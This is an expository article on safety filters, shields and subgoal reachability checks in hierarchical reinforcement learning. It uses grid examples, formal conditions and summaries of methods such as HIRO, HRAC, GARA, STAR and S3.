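# Checking subgoals and options before they are issued: reachability filters and shields in hierarchical reinforcement learning

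## Managers, workers and safety constraints

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a machine to make decisions in layers. An upper policy, the manager, chooses a command, such as "go through that doorway" or "dock with the charger". A lower policy, the worker, carries it out through many small actions, such as motor torques or single moves on a grid, before the manager chooses again. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) trace the terms "manager" and "worker" to feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1993. In that scheme, managers set subgoals and reward workers for reaching them.

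The manager and the worker usually learn by trial and error, which is a problem wherever an error can cause damage. A trained policy is not guaranteed to be safe either, so engineers often add a filter that checks each choice before it takes effect. In a hierarchy, the filter can check the manager's commands. An approved command can still be unsafe, because the worker may pass through dangerous states on its way to a safe destination. The central problem of the subject is how much a check on commands can guarantee about the worker's behaviour.

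### The decision process underneath

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, drawn from a set S, and the agent picks an action aₜ from a set A. The world then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and pays a numerical reward rₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return,

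E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a small grid example that is also useful for what follows. The grid has four rooms connected by narrow hallways. Each state is a cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3, and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is.

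### Two ways to issue a command

A command can be a subgoal, which is a state or set of states that the worker must reach. The manager issues a new subgoal every k steps. A single worker policy π(a | s, g) handles every subgoal because it takes the subgoal g as an extra input. Such a worker is called goal-conditioned.

A well-known system of this kind is HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a simulated four-legged robot. HIRO's manager outputs a desired change gₜ, so the target is the state sₜ + gₜ. On the steps in between, a fixed rule recomputes g so that the target stays in the same place while the robot moves. At every step the worker earns

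−‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖,

the negative distance between the state it has just reached and the target. The reward for the task itself goes to the manager.

The worker's reward formula has no term for danger. If a pit lies between the robot and its target, and the robot could scramble across the edge, the quick crossing earns more reward than the slow detour. In the robot experiments, the distance is calculated from positions only, so speed on arrival does not affect the reward either.

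The other common command is an option, a packaged behaviour that runs until its own stopping rule ends it. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple (I, π, β):

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that picks actions while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option stops on arriving in state s.

An option for opening a door, for example, may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. In the four-rooms example, the agent is given eight hallway options, two per room. Each one takes the agent from anywhere in its room to one of the two exits, and stops as soon as the agent leaves the room. Because moves sometimes slip, the same option started from the same cell can follow many different routes and occasionally end in the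 wrong hallway.

A subgoal that lasts k steps is in effect an option that can start in any state and stops after k steps, and Klissarov and colleagues treat goal-conditioned policies as a type of option. For a filter, the important difference is that it can test every option on a manager's list of eight, but it can't test subgoals one by one when they fill a continuous space, as they usually do.

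### What the manager gets to see

A decision point is a time step at which no command is running, either because the episode has just started or because the last command has just ended. In the standard arrangement, called call-and-return, the manager chooses a command only at decision points.

Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps take varying amounts of time. When the manager picks option o in state s, its record for planning contains the state s′ in which o stopped, the number of steps taken and the discounted sum of rewards along the way, but not the states in between. A designer could penalize dangerous states, but the penalty would appear only as part of that sum, combined with every other reward and averaged over many runs.

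Planning with options is fast because the planner ignores the individual steps inside each option. When the goal was one of the hallways, two rounds of calculation with hallway options produced an optimal plan for the whole grid, while two rounds with single moves reached only the cells within two moves of the goal.

Call-and-return execution commits the agent to an option until it ends, even when new information makes the option a poor choice. Sutton and colleagues let the agent interrupt an option whenever switching has a higher expected return, and they show that, for fixed options, this never lowers the return. Their test compares only rewards, so an option that crosses a hazard will keep running unless switching has a higher expected return.

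### Bad states, and how strictly to avoid them

The simplest safety requirement names a set B of bad states (collisions, falls, a forbidden zone) and demands that the system never enter it. Since a system that stands still forever may satisfy this, designers pair it with a target set T. The result is a reach-avoid objective: get to T without touching B on the way. Write the route, meaning the full sequence of states during one command, as s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The route meets the objective if

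sₙ ∈ T, and sᵢ ∉ B for every i from 0 to n.

The first condition concerns only the last state, the second concerns all of them.

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) builds a hierarchy directly on this split, which it calls "high-level reach and low-level avoid". The environment is a map of rooms with moving obstacles. When the agent enters a room, a planner picks the exit door, and a worker policy trained for that room and door tries to reach it without entering a bad state. The planner is responsible for reaching the target room, and the workers are responsible for avoiding B. The planner needs each worker's probability of success, so even here "avoid" is a matter of probability.

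"Never enter B" is a hard constraint, which every step of every run must satisfy. A large part of the research on safe reinforcement learning solves an easier problem, in which each violation adds some amount to a total and the policy must keep the expected total within a limit. Such a limit is the right constraint for some problems, where no single step needs to be forbidden. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds.

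For collisions a budget fits badly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the main alternatives, three of which matter here. With discounting left out, they are:

| Constraint | Condition on a policy |
|---|---|
| Cost budget | expected number of steps spent in B ≤ ξ |
| Chance constraint | probability of entering B at least once ≤ ξ |
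| Hard constraint | probability of being in B is 0 at every step |

A worker that enters B in one run out of a hundred and stays there for 50 steps averages half a bad step per run. So does a worker that enters B for a single step in every second run. Both meet a budget of 0.5, although their chances of a violation are 1% and 50%. A chance constraint with a limit of 5% would accept only the first worker, and a hard constraint would reject both. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of entering B is never larger than the expected number of bad steps, so a budget well below one limits the chance of an accident. A budget of one doesn't, because it allows one bad step in every run.

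Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) also criticize budgets in *Safe Score Matching*, because even the best policy under a budget can violate the constraint on individual runs. They describe safety by a function h(s) that is positive exactly when the state violates the constraint, and require h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every t. Unlike a budget, which bounds a sum, this requirement bounds the largest value of h along the route, so a good stretch later on cannot make up for a crash.

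Hard constraints also have a drawback in environments with any randomness, because a filter that enforces one must treat an unlikely violation just like a likely one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave erratically. In that case, the best anyone can offer is a small probability of failure rather than an absolute guarantee.

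### Three ways a filter can act

After a filter checks a choice, it can respond in one of three ways. Researchers have worked out most of this for single actions, and the same operations apply to commands.

A filter can remove unsafe choices before the policy picks one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this masking. The filter sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The policy then chooses from the remaining actions. Masking requires computing the whole set of safe choices in advance, which is easy for a short list of options but hard for a continuous space of subgoals.

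It can also let the policy choose and then replace an unsafe choice with the nearest safe one. For a proposed action a, the filter solves

minimise dist(a, â) over all â that pass the check.

This is projection, and it suits subgoals well because they are coordinates, which have a natural measure of distance. Options often have no such measure. For example, it is unclear which option is nearest to opening a door. Projection also moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so a learning agent tries choices on that edge far more often than choices well inside it. A cruder version replaces unsafe proposals with a fixed fallback, such as braking.

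The third possibility is to make risky choices less likely without forbidding them. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do this for options. If the manager would choose option o with probability Π(o | s), the filtered manager chooses it with probability

Π⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) · Π(o | s) / Z,

where P(safe | s, o) is the estimated probability that the whole option runs safely and Z makes the results sum to one. Suppose a manager gives three options a third each, and they finish safely with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.1. After reweighting, the manager picks them with probability 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the chance of a violation drops from 33% to 9%. Masking is the special case in which every safety estimate is either 0 or 1.

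Because reweighting divides by Z, it shifts the manager towards the safer of the available options without checking whether even the safest is safe enough. If all three options were safe with probability 0.1, the formula would return the original probabilities of one third each, and the filter would change nothing. A mask would have removed all three, and the system would then need a fallback.

### Why check at the top

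One advantage of checking a manager's commands is that there are fewer of them than there are actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, or 1,000 times in a 30-second mission. If a manager on the same drone issued a command every 50 steps, it would make 20 decisions, and a filter would have 1.5 seconds between checks instead of 0.03. Some checks need heavy computation and may be feasible only with the extra time.

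Each of those decisions also covers a longer stretch of the future. Ascari and colleagues describe a car that accelerates towards a green light. A filter that looks one step ahead will approve the action because it is harmless at that moment, yet it may leave too little room to brake when the light turns red. A check on the whole manoeuvre can catch this. A filter on single actions can also look far ahead if it has a model of the environment, so long commands help most when no such model exists. The shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe, for example, reject an action even when it leads to danger many steps later.

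Commands are also easier for people to read. As Klissarov and colleagues note, an observer can follow and correct "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor", but would understand little from a list of forces at a robot's joints. Subgoals can be simple positions, such as the x and y coordinates relative to the robot used in the experiments in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Not every design has this benefit, because some systems learn their commands as strings of numbers with no obvious meaning.

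All three advantages come from skipping the step-by-step detail, but the safety proof for single actions depends on that detail. Krasowski and colleagues argue by induction. The system starts in a state with at least one verified action, and every verified action leads only to safe states that also have one, so the system is safe at every step. If commands replace actions, the same argument covers only the states in which the manager chooses a command. On the drone's mission, 980 other states lie between those decision points. A filter may check only where a command leads, whether some safe route goes there, or every route this particular worker might take. A command can pass either of the first two checks even if the worker flies through B, so approval alone does not guarantee safety between decision points.

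## Safe endpoints, safe routes and what a check on a command proves

Each of the three checks on a command has a precise definition. Let s be the current state, g the state that the command aims at, and B, as before, the set of bad states. The tests are then:

| Test | Approves the command if |
|---|---|
| Endpoint check | g ∉ B |
| Some-route check | the environment allows at least one route s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from s to g with sᵢ ∉ B for every i |
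| Every-route check | sᵢ ∉ B for every i, on every route that the actual worker may take under the command |

An option doesn't specify a goal, so an endpoint check has to cover every state where the option may stop.

The some-route check depends only on the environment, while the every-route check also depends on the worker. If the worker always arrives at g, a command that passes the every-route check also passes the other two. But if the worker never moves from its safe starting cell, every command passes the every-route check, even one to walk into a pit.

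### One command on a small grid

This example uses a grid of 5 columns and 3 rows. Each cell is written as (column, row), with row 3 at the top. The worker starts at (1,2), the goal is (5,2), and the only bad state is the hazard at (3,2), halfway between them. The worker moves one cell up, down, left or right, never slips, and loses one point per move.

The shortest route runs along the middle row in 4 moves and crosses the hazard. The shortest safe route takes 6 moves, because the worker must leave the middle row before column 3 and return afterwards.

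The endpoint check approves the command (5,2) because the goal is not the hazard. The some-route check also approves it because the 6-move detour avoids the hazard. The every-route check rejects it because this worker will take the 4-move route through the hazard.

A designer could change the worker's reward to subtract p points for entering the hazard. The worker would then lose 4 + p points on the straight route and 6 on the detour, so the best policy takes the detour whenever p is greater than 2. But training may not find that policy, even with a large penalty, so the filter still needs evidence that the trained worker takes the detour.

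The manager can also solve the problem by issuing the commands (1,3), (5,3) and (5,2) in turn. Each command has only one shortest route, and none of these routes touches the hazard. The trip takes 6 moves, the same as the best detour. Two commands are not enough if the worker may take any shortest route, because after any first command that passes the every-route check, at least one shortest route to (5,2) still crosses the hazard.

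It is easy to pick the wrong intermediate goal. The cell (3,3), just above the hazard, looks like a natural first stop on the detour. From the start it is 3 moves away, and there are three shortest routes:

- up, right, right, through (1,3) and (2,3)
- right, up, right, through (2,2) and (2,3)
- right, right, up, through (2,2) and (3,2)

The last one crosses the hazard. The other two are no faster, so a worker that optimizes only for speed may take it. The every-route check therefore rejects (3,3), while the endpoint and some-route checks approve it.

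The verdict depends on how much the designer can establish about the worker. From the start, the manager could name 13 other safe cells as goals. The endpoint and some-route checks approve all 13. If each command runs for exactly as many moves as the goal is away, the every-route check approves the following numbers:

| What the designer has established about the worker | Goals approved, out of 13 |
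|---|---|
| Nothing about which way it moves | 3 |
| It takes one of the shortest routes | 5 |
| It makes its vertical moves first, then its horizontal ones | 11 |

With a more precise description of the worker, the check can approve more commands, but approval then depends on the description staying accurate. For a worker that moves vertically first, (3,3) is a safe command. If further training made the worker move horizontally first, the same command would send it across the hazard.

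### Extending the guarantee to a whole run

The every-route check covers only one command. To guarantee safety for a whole run, every state in which the worker could finish a command must also have a safe next command.

Let K be a set of safe states in which the system can always continue. More exactly, every state in K has either a safe way to wait, meaning a behaviour that can go on forever without entering B, or at least one admissible command. A command is admissible in a state s if it meets two conditions:

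1. Every route that the worker may take from s under the command stays outside B.
2. Every state in which the command may end belongs to K.

The system never enters B if the run starts in K, the manager issues only admissible commands, each command lasts at least one time step, and the system waits safely when no admissible command is available.

The proof is by induction on the number of commands. The first decision point is in K by assumption. Suppose that the nth decision point is in K and that the system has been safe so far. If the system waits, it stays safe forever. If the manager issues a command, condition 1 keeps every state along the route outside B, even if the command never ends. If the command ends, condition 2 puts the next decision point in K. Since each command lasts at least one step, the induction covers every time step of the run.

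This is the same kind of induction used for single actions, with condition 1 added to cover the states between decision points. K appears in its own definition, but the proof works for any set that fits the definition. Some temporal-logic shields find the largest such set by starting with all safe states and deleting dead ends until none remain.

The result guarantees safety but not progress, because a system that waits at (1,2) forever satisfies it. To get the worker to the goal as well, the designer can require every command to end and to reduce the number of commands remaining. On the grid, two commands remain after (1,3), one after (5,3) and none after (5,2).

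### What goes wrong without each condition

Without condition 1, the manager could issue (5,2) from the start. The command meets condition 2 because it ends at the goal, where the worker can stand still forever, but the worker enters the hazard on the way.

A counterexample to dropping condition 2 needs a place where the worker can't stop. Suppose the cell (2,2) slopes so steeply that the worker's next cell is the hazard whatever it does there. From the start, the command (2,2) has only one route, a single move, and both states on that route are outside B, so the command passes the every-route check. Once the worker arrives, its next step enters B whether it waits or receives another command.

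Momentum creates the same trap in practice. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it reaches a subgoal 1 metre in front of a wall at that speed, every state so far has been safe, but a collision is certain. A subgoal that specifies only a position, as in HIRO's robot experiments, counts as reached whether the robot has stopped there or is about to hit the wall.

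Checking only one command ahead is too weak to replace condition 2. Such a filter would approve a command if it ends where some other command passes the every-route check. Suppose that (2,3) slopes as well, so that the only way out of it is down into (2,2). The command (2,3) has a safe route from (1,3), and the command (2,2) has one from (2,3), so the filter approves (2,3). Yet once the worker reaches (2,3), its only path leads into the hazard in two moves. The definition of K excludes (2,2) as a dead end, and then excludes (2,3) because it leads only to (2,2).

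### When an endpoint check is enough

An endpoint check can cover the whole route if the worker doesn't have enough time to reach a bad state between two safe ends. Suppose the worker moves at most v metres per step and arrives within k steps. After i steps, it is at most iv metres from its start and at most (k − i)v metres from its goal, so it is always within kv/2 metres of at least one of them. If the start and the goal are both more than kv/2 metres from every bad state, the worker can't reach a bad state along the way.

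On the grid, where v is one cell per move, this rule gives the right answer for all the commands so far. The command from (1,2) to (5,2) takes 4 moves, so each end must be more than 2 cells from the hazard, counting horizontal and vertical steps. The start is exactly 2 cells away, so the rule rejects the command. The command from (1,3) to (5,3) also takes 4 moves, but both ends are 3 cells from the hazard, so the rule approves it. From the start cell, the rule approves the same five goals as the every-route check for a worker that takes any shortest route.

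The rule can also be too cautious. It rejects a command from (3,3) to (5,3) because (3,3) is only one cell from the hazard, even though the only shortest route runs safely along the top row. The rule also relies on the worker arriving on time. A worker that wanders for 10 moves before arriving needs a margin of more than 5 cells, which this grid doesn't have.

An endpoint check without a margin is enough if something else already keeps the worker out of B at every step. The check stops the manager from sending the worker to a forbidden goal, and the guard on the worker keeps it out of B along the way. ITES, a method by Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, trains a manager to generate safe subgoals and a worker to carry them out safely.

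When a command lasts one step, its route contains only the current state, which is already safe, and the next state. A filter that checks every state where the worker may land has therefore checked every route. The induction above then becomes the standard proof for filters on single actions.

The drawback is that the manager now decides at every step. The safe trip across the grid takes six commands instead of three. The drone from the previous section would go from 20 checks per mission back to 1,000, and planning would lose its speed advantage too.

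Longer commands give the worker more opportunities to take a dangerous route. With a worker that may take any shortest route from the start cell, every safe goal within 2 moves passes the every-route check, and none of the eight goals farther away does. But distance from the hazard also matters. The 4-move command from (1,3) to (5,3) passes. A manager that can vary command length could use short commands near hazards and long ones elsewhere, which would keep part of the hierarchy's benefit.

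### Why a planner can accept one safe route

In hierarchical planning, a computer plans in large steps and fills in the details later. The Berkeley doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may involve millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. A planner needs to reason about larger steps, such as giving a conference talk, and to tell whether a plan made of them works before considering how to carry out each one.

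In 2007 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed an "angelic" semantics for such steps. It describes a large step by the states the agent can reach through some refinement, a detailed way of carrying out the step. The uncertainty about the details is harmless because the planner will later choose them to suit its goal. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2015) contrasts this with demonic uncertainty, where the environment picks the outcome and the plan has to work for every possible outcome.

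Confusing the two can make an easy problem look impossible. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a robot can put down a block from the left or from the right, and its gripper ends up on that side. Suppose a simplified model omits the choice of side. If the planner treats the gripper's final position as demonic, no plan can guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left, even though the robot could put the block down from the left.

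Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, put this into a formula. They treat a large step a as a set of detailed paths and value it by the cheapest one:

V[a](s, s′) = inf { cost(p) : p ∈ a, and p runs from s to s′ }.

If no path in the set connects the two states, the value is infinite. On the grid, let a be the set of all safe routes and let each move add 1 to a route's total. Then V[a] from (1,2) to (5,2) is 6. This is finite, so a safe route exists, which is all the some-route check requires. The unsafe routes don't matter because the planner can find a safe one and have the robot follow it move by move.

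The manager sends only the goal. Even if the filter has found the 6-move detour, the worker receives "(5,2)" and chooses a route according to its own training. Approving the command because a safe route exists assumes that the worker will choose as the planner would have. Unless the designer can show this, the filter has to treat the worker's choice as demonic, even if the worker isn't hostile, because the filter has no control over which route it takes.

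In *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022), a planner with a map finds a path that takes a sweeping robot to its charger while avoiding walls and cats, and passes it on as a series of subgoals. At each step, the worker earns a reward for the distance it has gained towards the next subgoal. That reward does not keep the worker on the planned path, so it may drift into a cat between one safe subgoal and the next.

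One remedy is to make the route part of the command. In an example from Vega-Brown and Roy, a step contains only paths that stay inside one region until they end in the next. If the region contains no hazard, every path in the step is safe. Someone still has to show that a trained worker stays inside the region.

Xiong and colleagues try to do this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step as the worker approaches. Once V is below some constant C, it stays below C, so the worker can't leave the region where V is below C while it heads for that subgoal. The planner rejects any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle. If V were exact, this check would cover every route the worker could take from a start inside the region.

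In *HiSaRL*, a neural network learns the function from examples of the worker's behaviour. In tests, the learned function broke the required conditions in up to 0.3% of cases, so the region is an estimate. The bound also doesn't apply while the robot is moving from one subgoal's region to the next. A shield can send the robot back to the previous subgoal, but only after it has left the old region without entering the new one.

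Which errors are acceptable in a filter's model also depends on whether the filter requires one safe route or requires every route to be safe. If one safe route is enough, the model must not include routes that don't exist, because the filter may then approve a command that no worker could carry out safely. If every route must be safe, the model has to cover all the routes the worker might take. It may also include impossible routes, though the filter will then reject some safe commands. Forward reachable sets usually err in this cautious direction.

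Suppose the manager on the grid sees only the worker's column. Column 3 contains two safe cells and, in the middle row, the hazard. A some-route check can approve a crossing because the worker could use one of the safe cells, but an every-route check has to reject it unless the designer can show that the worker never enters the hazard cell.

### What abstraction theorems require

Abstraction theorems state when a plan that works in a simplified model also works in a detailed one. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, prove such theorems for settings where the agent's actions have predictable effects. If the simplified model is a sound abstraction and a sequence of large steps achieves some condition in it, then, as in the some-route check, at least one executable refinement of that sequence achieves the corresponding condition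 in the detailed model.

Their delivery example shows how a designer can represent a problem along a route in the upper-level model. One route to a café passes through a location that express shipments may not enter. The simplified model omits that location but labels express shipments as priority and bars priority shipments from the whole route. A manager could rule out commands in the same way. If a worker's route varies, the ban would have to apply whenever any of its possible routes passes through the forbidden location.

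Whether a plan succeeds can depend on chance events in the environment as well as the agent's choices. In *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023), a driver may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road and can repair it only where there is a spare. The shortest route from location 11 to location 13 runs through location 12, which has no spare. Taking it is a weak plan, which succeeds if the outcomes are favourable. A strong plan, which succeeds whatever the outcomes, takes the longer route through locations 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares.

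For a strong plan in the simplified model to have a strong refinement in the detailed one, the theorem requires two things:

- The models must agree about how each large step can end. A step such as "drive there and try to fix any flat" has three outcomes: no flat, a repaired flat, or a flat without a spare. Each must correspond to something that can happen in the detailed model, and the detailed model must allow no others.
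- The agent must always have a strategy for bringing each step to an end, however the environment reacts. In a stricter version of this requirement, every way of carrying out the step comes to an end, so even a "dumb executor" will finish it.

If these conditions hold, the agent has some strategy that works however the environment reacts. This treats the environment's choices as demonic (the worst case for the agent) and the agent's own choices as angelic (the best case). A trained worker may follow a different strategy from the one the theorem proves exists. The stricter version guarantees that such a worker finishes the step, but not that it ends in a good state.

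Some environments have no strong plan. The grid becomes one of them if moves slip as they do in the four-rooms example, with a probability of 1/9 for each unintended direction. Every safe crossing passes through (3,1) or (3,3), and from either cell the worker has at least a 1/9 chance of landing in the hazard on its next move. A some-route check would still approve the crossing because the worker might avoid the hazard, but an every-route check would reject it however well the worker was trained.

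Another difficulty is that the matching conditions compare the two models only before and after a large step. A simplified model in which the command (5,2) takes the worker from (1,2) to (5,2) agrees with the detailed model at both points, even though the worker crosses the hazard in between.

An endpoint check can detect hazards along the route if the state records them. The models in the tyre example record which locations the driver has visited. A designer could add a similar flag to the grid, which switches on when the worker enters (3,2) and never switches off. The command (5,2) then ends in the state "at the goal, hazard visited", and an endpoint check that treats this state as bad will reject the command. If every command ends, checking the flag in all possible final states is equivalent to the every-route check. If a command might run forever, the worker could enter the hazard and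 never reach a final state, so the endpoint check could miss it. To predict the flag before issuing the command, the filter needs the same knowledge of the worker's possible routes as the every-route check.

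## Checking whether the worker can reach the subgoal

Many papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning include a check for "reachability", but they usually use the word more narrowly than safety engineers do. In safety engineering, reachability analysis aims to find every state that a system may occupy. Most work on subgoals checks only whether the worker can get to the subgoal in the time allowed. "Attainability" is a clearer name for this property. A subgoal can be attainable by a route that passes through bad states.

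Researchers developed reachability checks mainly to speed up learning. If a manager sets a subgoal that the worker can't reach before the next command, the manager learns little about whether the subgoal was a good choice. Limiting the straight-line distance to the subgoal helps only a little, because the worker may need a hundred steps to reach a point one metre away on the other side of a wall.

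### Keeping subgoals within k steps

HRAC, a method that Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measures distance in time steps instead. Its shortest transition distance is

d(s, s′) = the minimum, over all policies, of the expected number of steps from s to the first arrival in s′.

The k-step adjacent region of a state s contains every subgoal g with d(s, g) ≤ k, where k is the number of steps each command lasts. HRAC trains the manager to choose subgoals from this region.

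In a deterministic environment with an optimal worker, this restriction doesn't limit what the manager can make the worker do. Suppose the manager wants a state 30 steps away and each command lasts 10 steps. The worker completes only the first 10 steps of its route before the next command. The manager could have named the state the worker reaches at that point and got the same actions, because the first part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that, when a command lasts k steps, a nearer subgoal can always produce the same k actions as a distant one. The nearer subgoal therefore also exposes the worker to any hazard on that stretch of the route.

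Calculating d exactly is often as hard as training an optimal worker, so HRAC learns only whether two states are adjacent. It keeps a table of explored states and marks a pair as adjacent if any recorded run went from one to the other in at most k steps. The runs come from many stages of the worker's training, so a mark means that some version of the worker once got from one state to the other within k steps.

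A neural network ψ then converts each position into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. Let D be the distance between two embeddings. Training pushes D below a threshold ε for adjacent pairs and above it for all others, using a loss with two parts:

- max(D − ε, 0) for an adjacent pair
- max(ε + δ − D, 0) for any other pair

The experiments use ε = 1 and δ = 0.2. An adjacent pair with D = 1.3 has a loss of 0.3, so training pulls the embeddings together. A non-adjacent pair with D = 0.9 also has a loss of 0.3, so training pushes them apart until D reaches 1.2.

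The manager's own training loss then gains the term

η · max(‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ − ε, 0), with η = 20.

HRAC's penalty is zero for subgoals inside the learned region and grows with distance outside it. At an embedding distance of 1.5, it is 10. The penalty trains the manager to propose closer subgoals, but HRAC does not filter them, so the manager can still issue a distant one after training.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRAC with 10-step commands on two grid worlds and three tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant. They compared it with HIRO, a HIRO variant with a simpler worker reward, a method that relabels failed attempts as successes at other subgoals, and an older design with absolute target positions. Over five runs per task, HRAC roughly matched HIRO in one grid maze. On the other four tasks, it learned faster than every baseline and finished with higher rewards.

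In Ant Gather, one of the robot tasks, the robot earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each bomb it touches. The penalty for bombs is part of the manager's reward but not the worker's, as in HIRO. The adjacency labels don't account for bombs either, because they are based only on step counts.

A later paper, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, extends the theory to random environments. There the restriction can lower the manager's expected return, by at most

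μkR / (2(1 − γ)²),

where R is the largest reward per step. The number μ measures how unreliably an optimal worker reaches nearby subgoals, and is zero in a deterministic environment. With the manager's discount factor of 0.99 from the 2020 experiments, this bound exceeds the largest possible return once μ is above 0.02, so it is informative only for very reliable workers.

Two assumptions in the theory matter more for safety. The 2021 proof assumes that the manager's reward for a command depends only on the worker's starting and ending states. A penalty for touching a hazard along the way breaks this assumption unless the ending state records the contact. Both papers also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes accidents it can't recover from, such as falling into a pit.

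### Splitting regions until the answer is clear

HRAC's distance depends on the environment and not on the current worker. GARA, which Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) describe in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, tests what the current worker does from every state in a region. The manager chooses a region of the state space as its subgoal. Let Rₖ(G, G′) be the set of states where the worker may be after k steps if it starts anywhere in region G and aims for region G′. GARA looks for a division of the state space in which every pair of regions satisfies

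Rₖ(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or Rₖ(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

Either every state in G should lead to G′ or none should. If only some do, GARA splits G in two and tests each part again.

To estimate Rₖ, GARA trains a neural network to predict the worker's state k steps later. Ai2, a verification tool, then passes all of G through the network layer by layer and returns a set guaranteed to contain every resulting output. The guarantee covers only the network's predictions, which may differ from what the worker does.

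The set Ai2 computes is usually larger than the true set of outputs, so strict containment in the target is hard to establish. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen), the longer paper on GARA, therefore accepts a region if a large enough share of the predicted set lies inside the target. This tolerance suits a learning method, but an accepted region may then contain states from which the worker misses the target.

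The experiments used mazes in which an agent with a position and a velocity earned a reward only at the exit. Each command lasted 5 steps. Over 20 runs in a U-shaped maze, GARA's success rate came close to that of a hierarchy with hand-drawn regions. HIRO and two other methods that use raw states as subgoals did not learn to solve the maze in the same time. GARA can also distinguish states by velocity, which subgoals that specify only a position can't do. In one run, it separated states in the top-left corner this way because those already moving right were better placed to reach the other half of the maze.

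GARA learns poorly when the target region is far away. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) introduces its successor, STAR, which adds a layer between the manager and the worker. The manager picks a region every 30 steps, and every 10 steps the middle layer picks a nearby state for the worker to aim at.

Zadem and colleagues tested STAR on three tasks with the Ant robot. In Ant Maze, the robot walks through a maze. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. In Ant Maze Cam, it must face a camera to open the path. Over 10 runs, STAR reached higher success rates in fewer steps than GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON, a method that builds subgoals from slowly changing features of the state. GARA failed even on Ant Maze, and HRAC failed on the other two tasks.

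STAR's test for attainability is looser than its formal definition. It accepts a pair of regions if the predicted set covers at least 70% of the target's volume, so a predicted set that covers the whole target and also extends into the chasm would pass.

### Preferring predictable landings

A worker may be able to reach two subgoals but one far more reliably than the other. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. Its method, Stable Subgoal Selection, encourages the manager to choose the junction.

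S3 trains a network to predict the probability distribution of the landing state, the state in which a command ends. The distribution is a weighted sum of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct outcomes such as a block that drops into place and a block that jams. S3 then measures uncertainty as

U(s, g) = the sum of the variances of the landing state's coordinates.

The manager loses reward when U rises from one command to the next and gains reward when it falls. Over an episode these adjustments cancel, except for the first and last values of U. Srivastava and Jerath chose this form so that the extra reward would speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This is a limitation for safety, because if the best policy under the original reward crosses a hazard, it is still the best under S3.

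The experiments added S3 to HRAC and compared the result with plain HRAC and HIRO. They included Ant Push, in which a push in the wrong direction permanently blocks the way to the goal. The average success rates over five runs of 5 million steps were:

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 83.2% | 79.0% |

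The gain is clear only on Ant Fall. On Ant Push, the standard errors are at least 10 percentage points, and HRAC's equals its average success rate. With five runs, this means that practically all its successes came from a single run.

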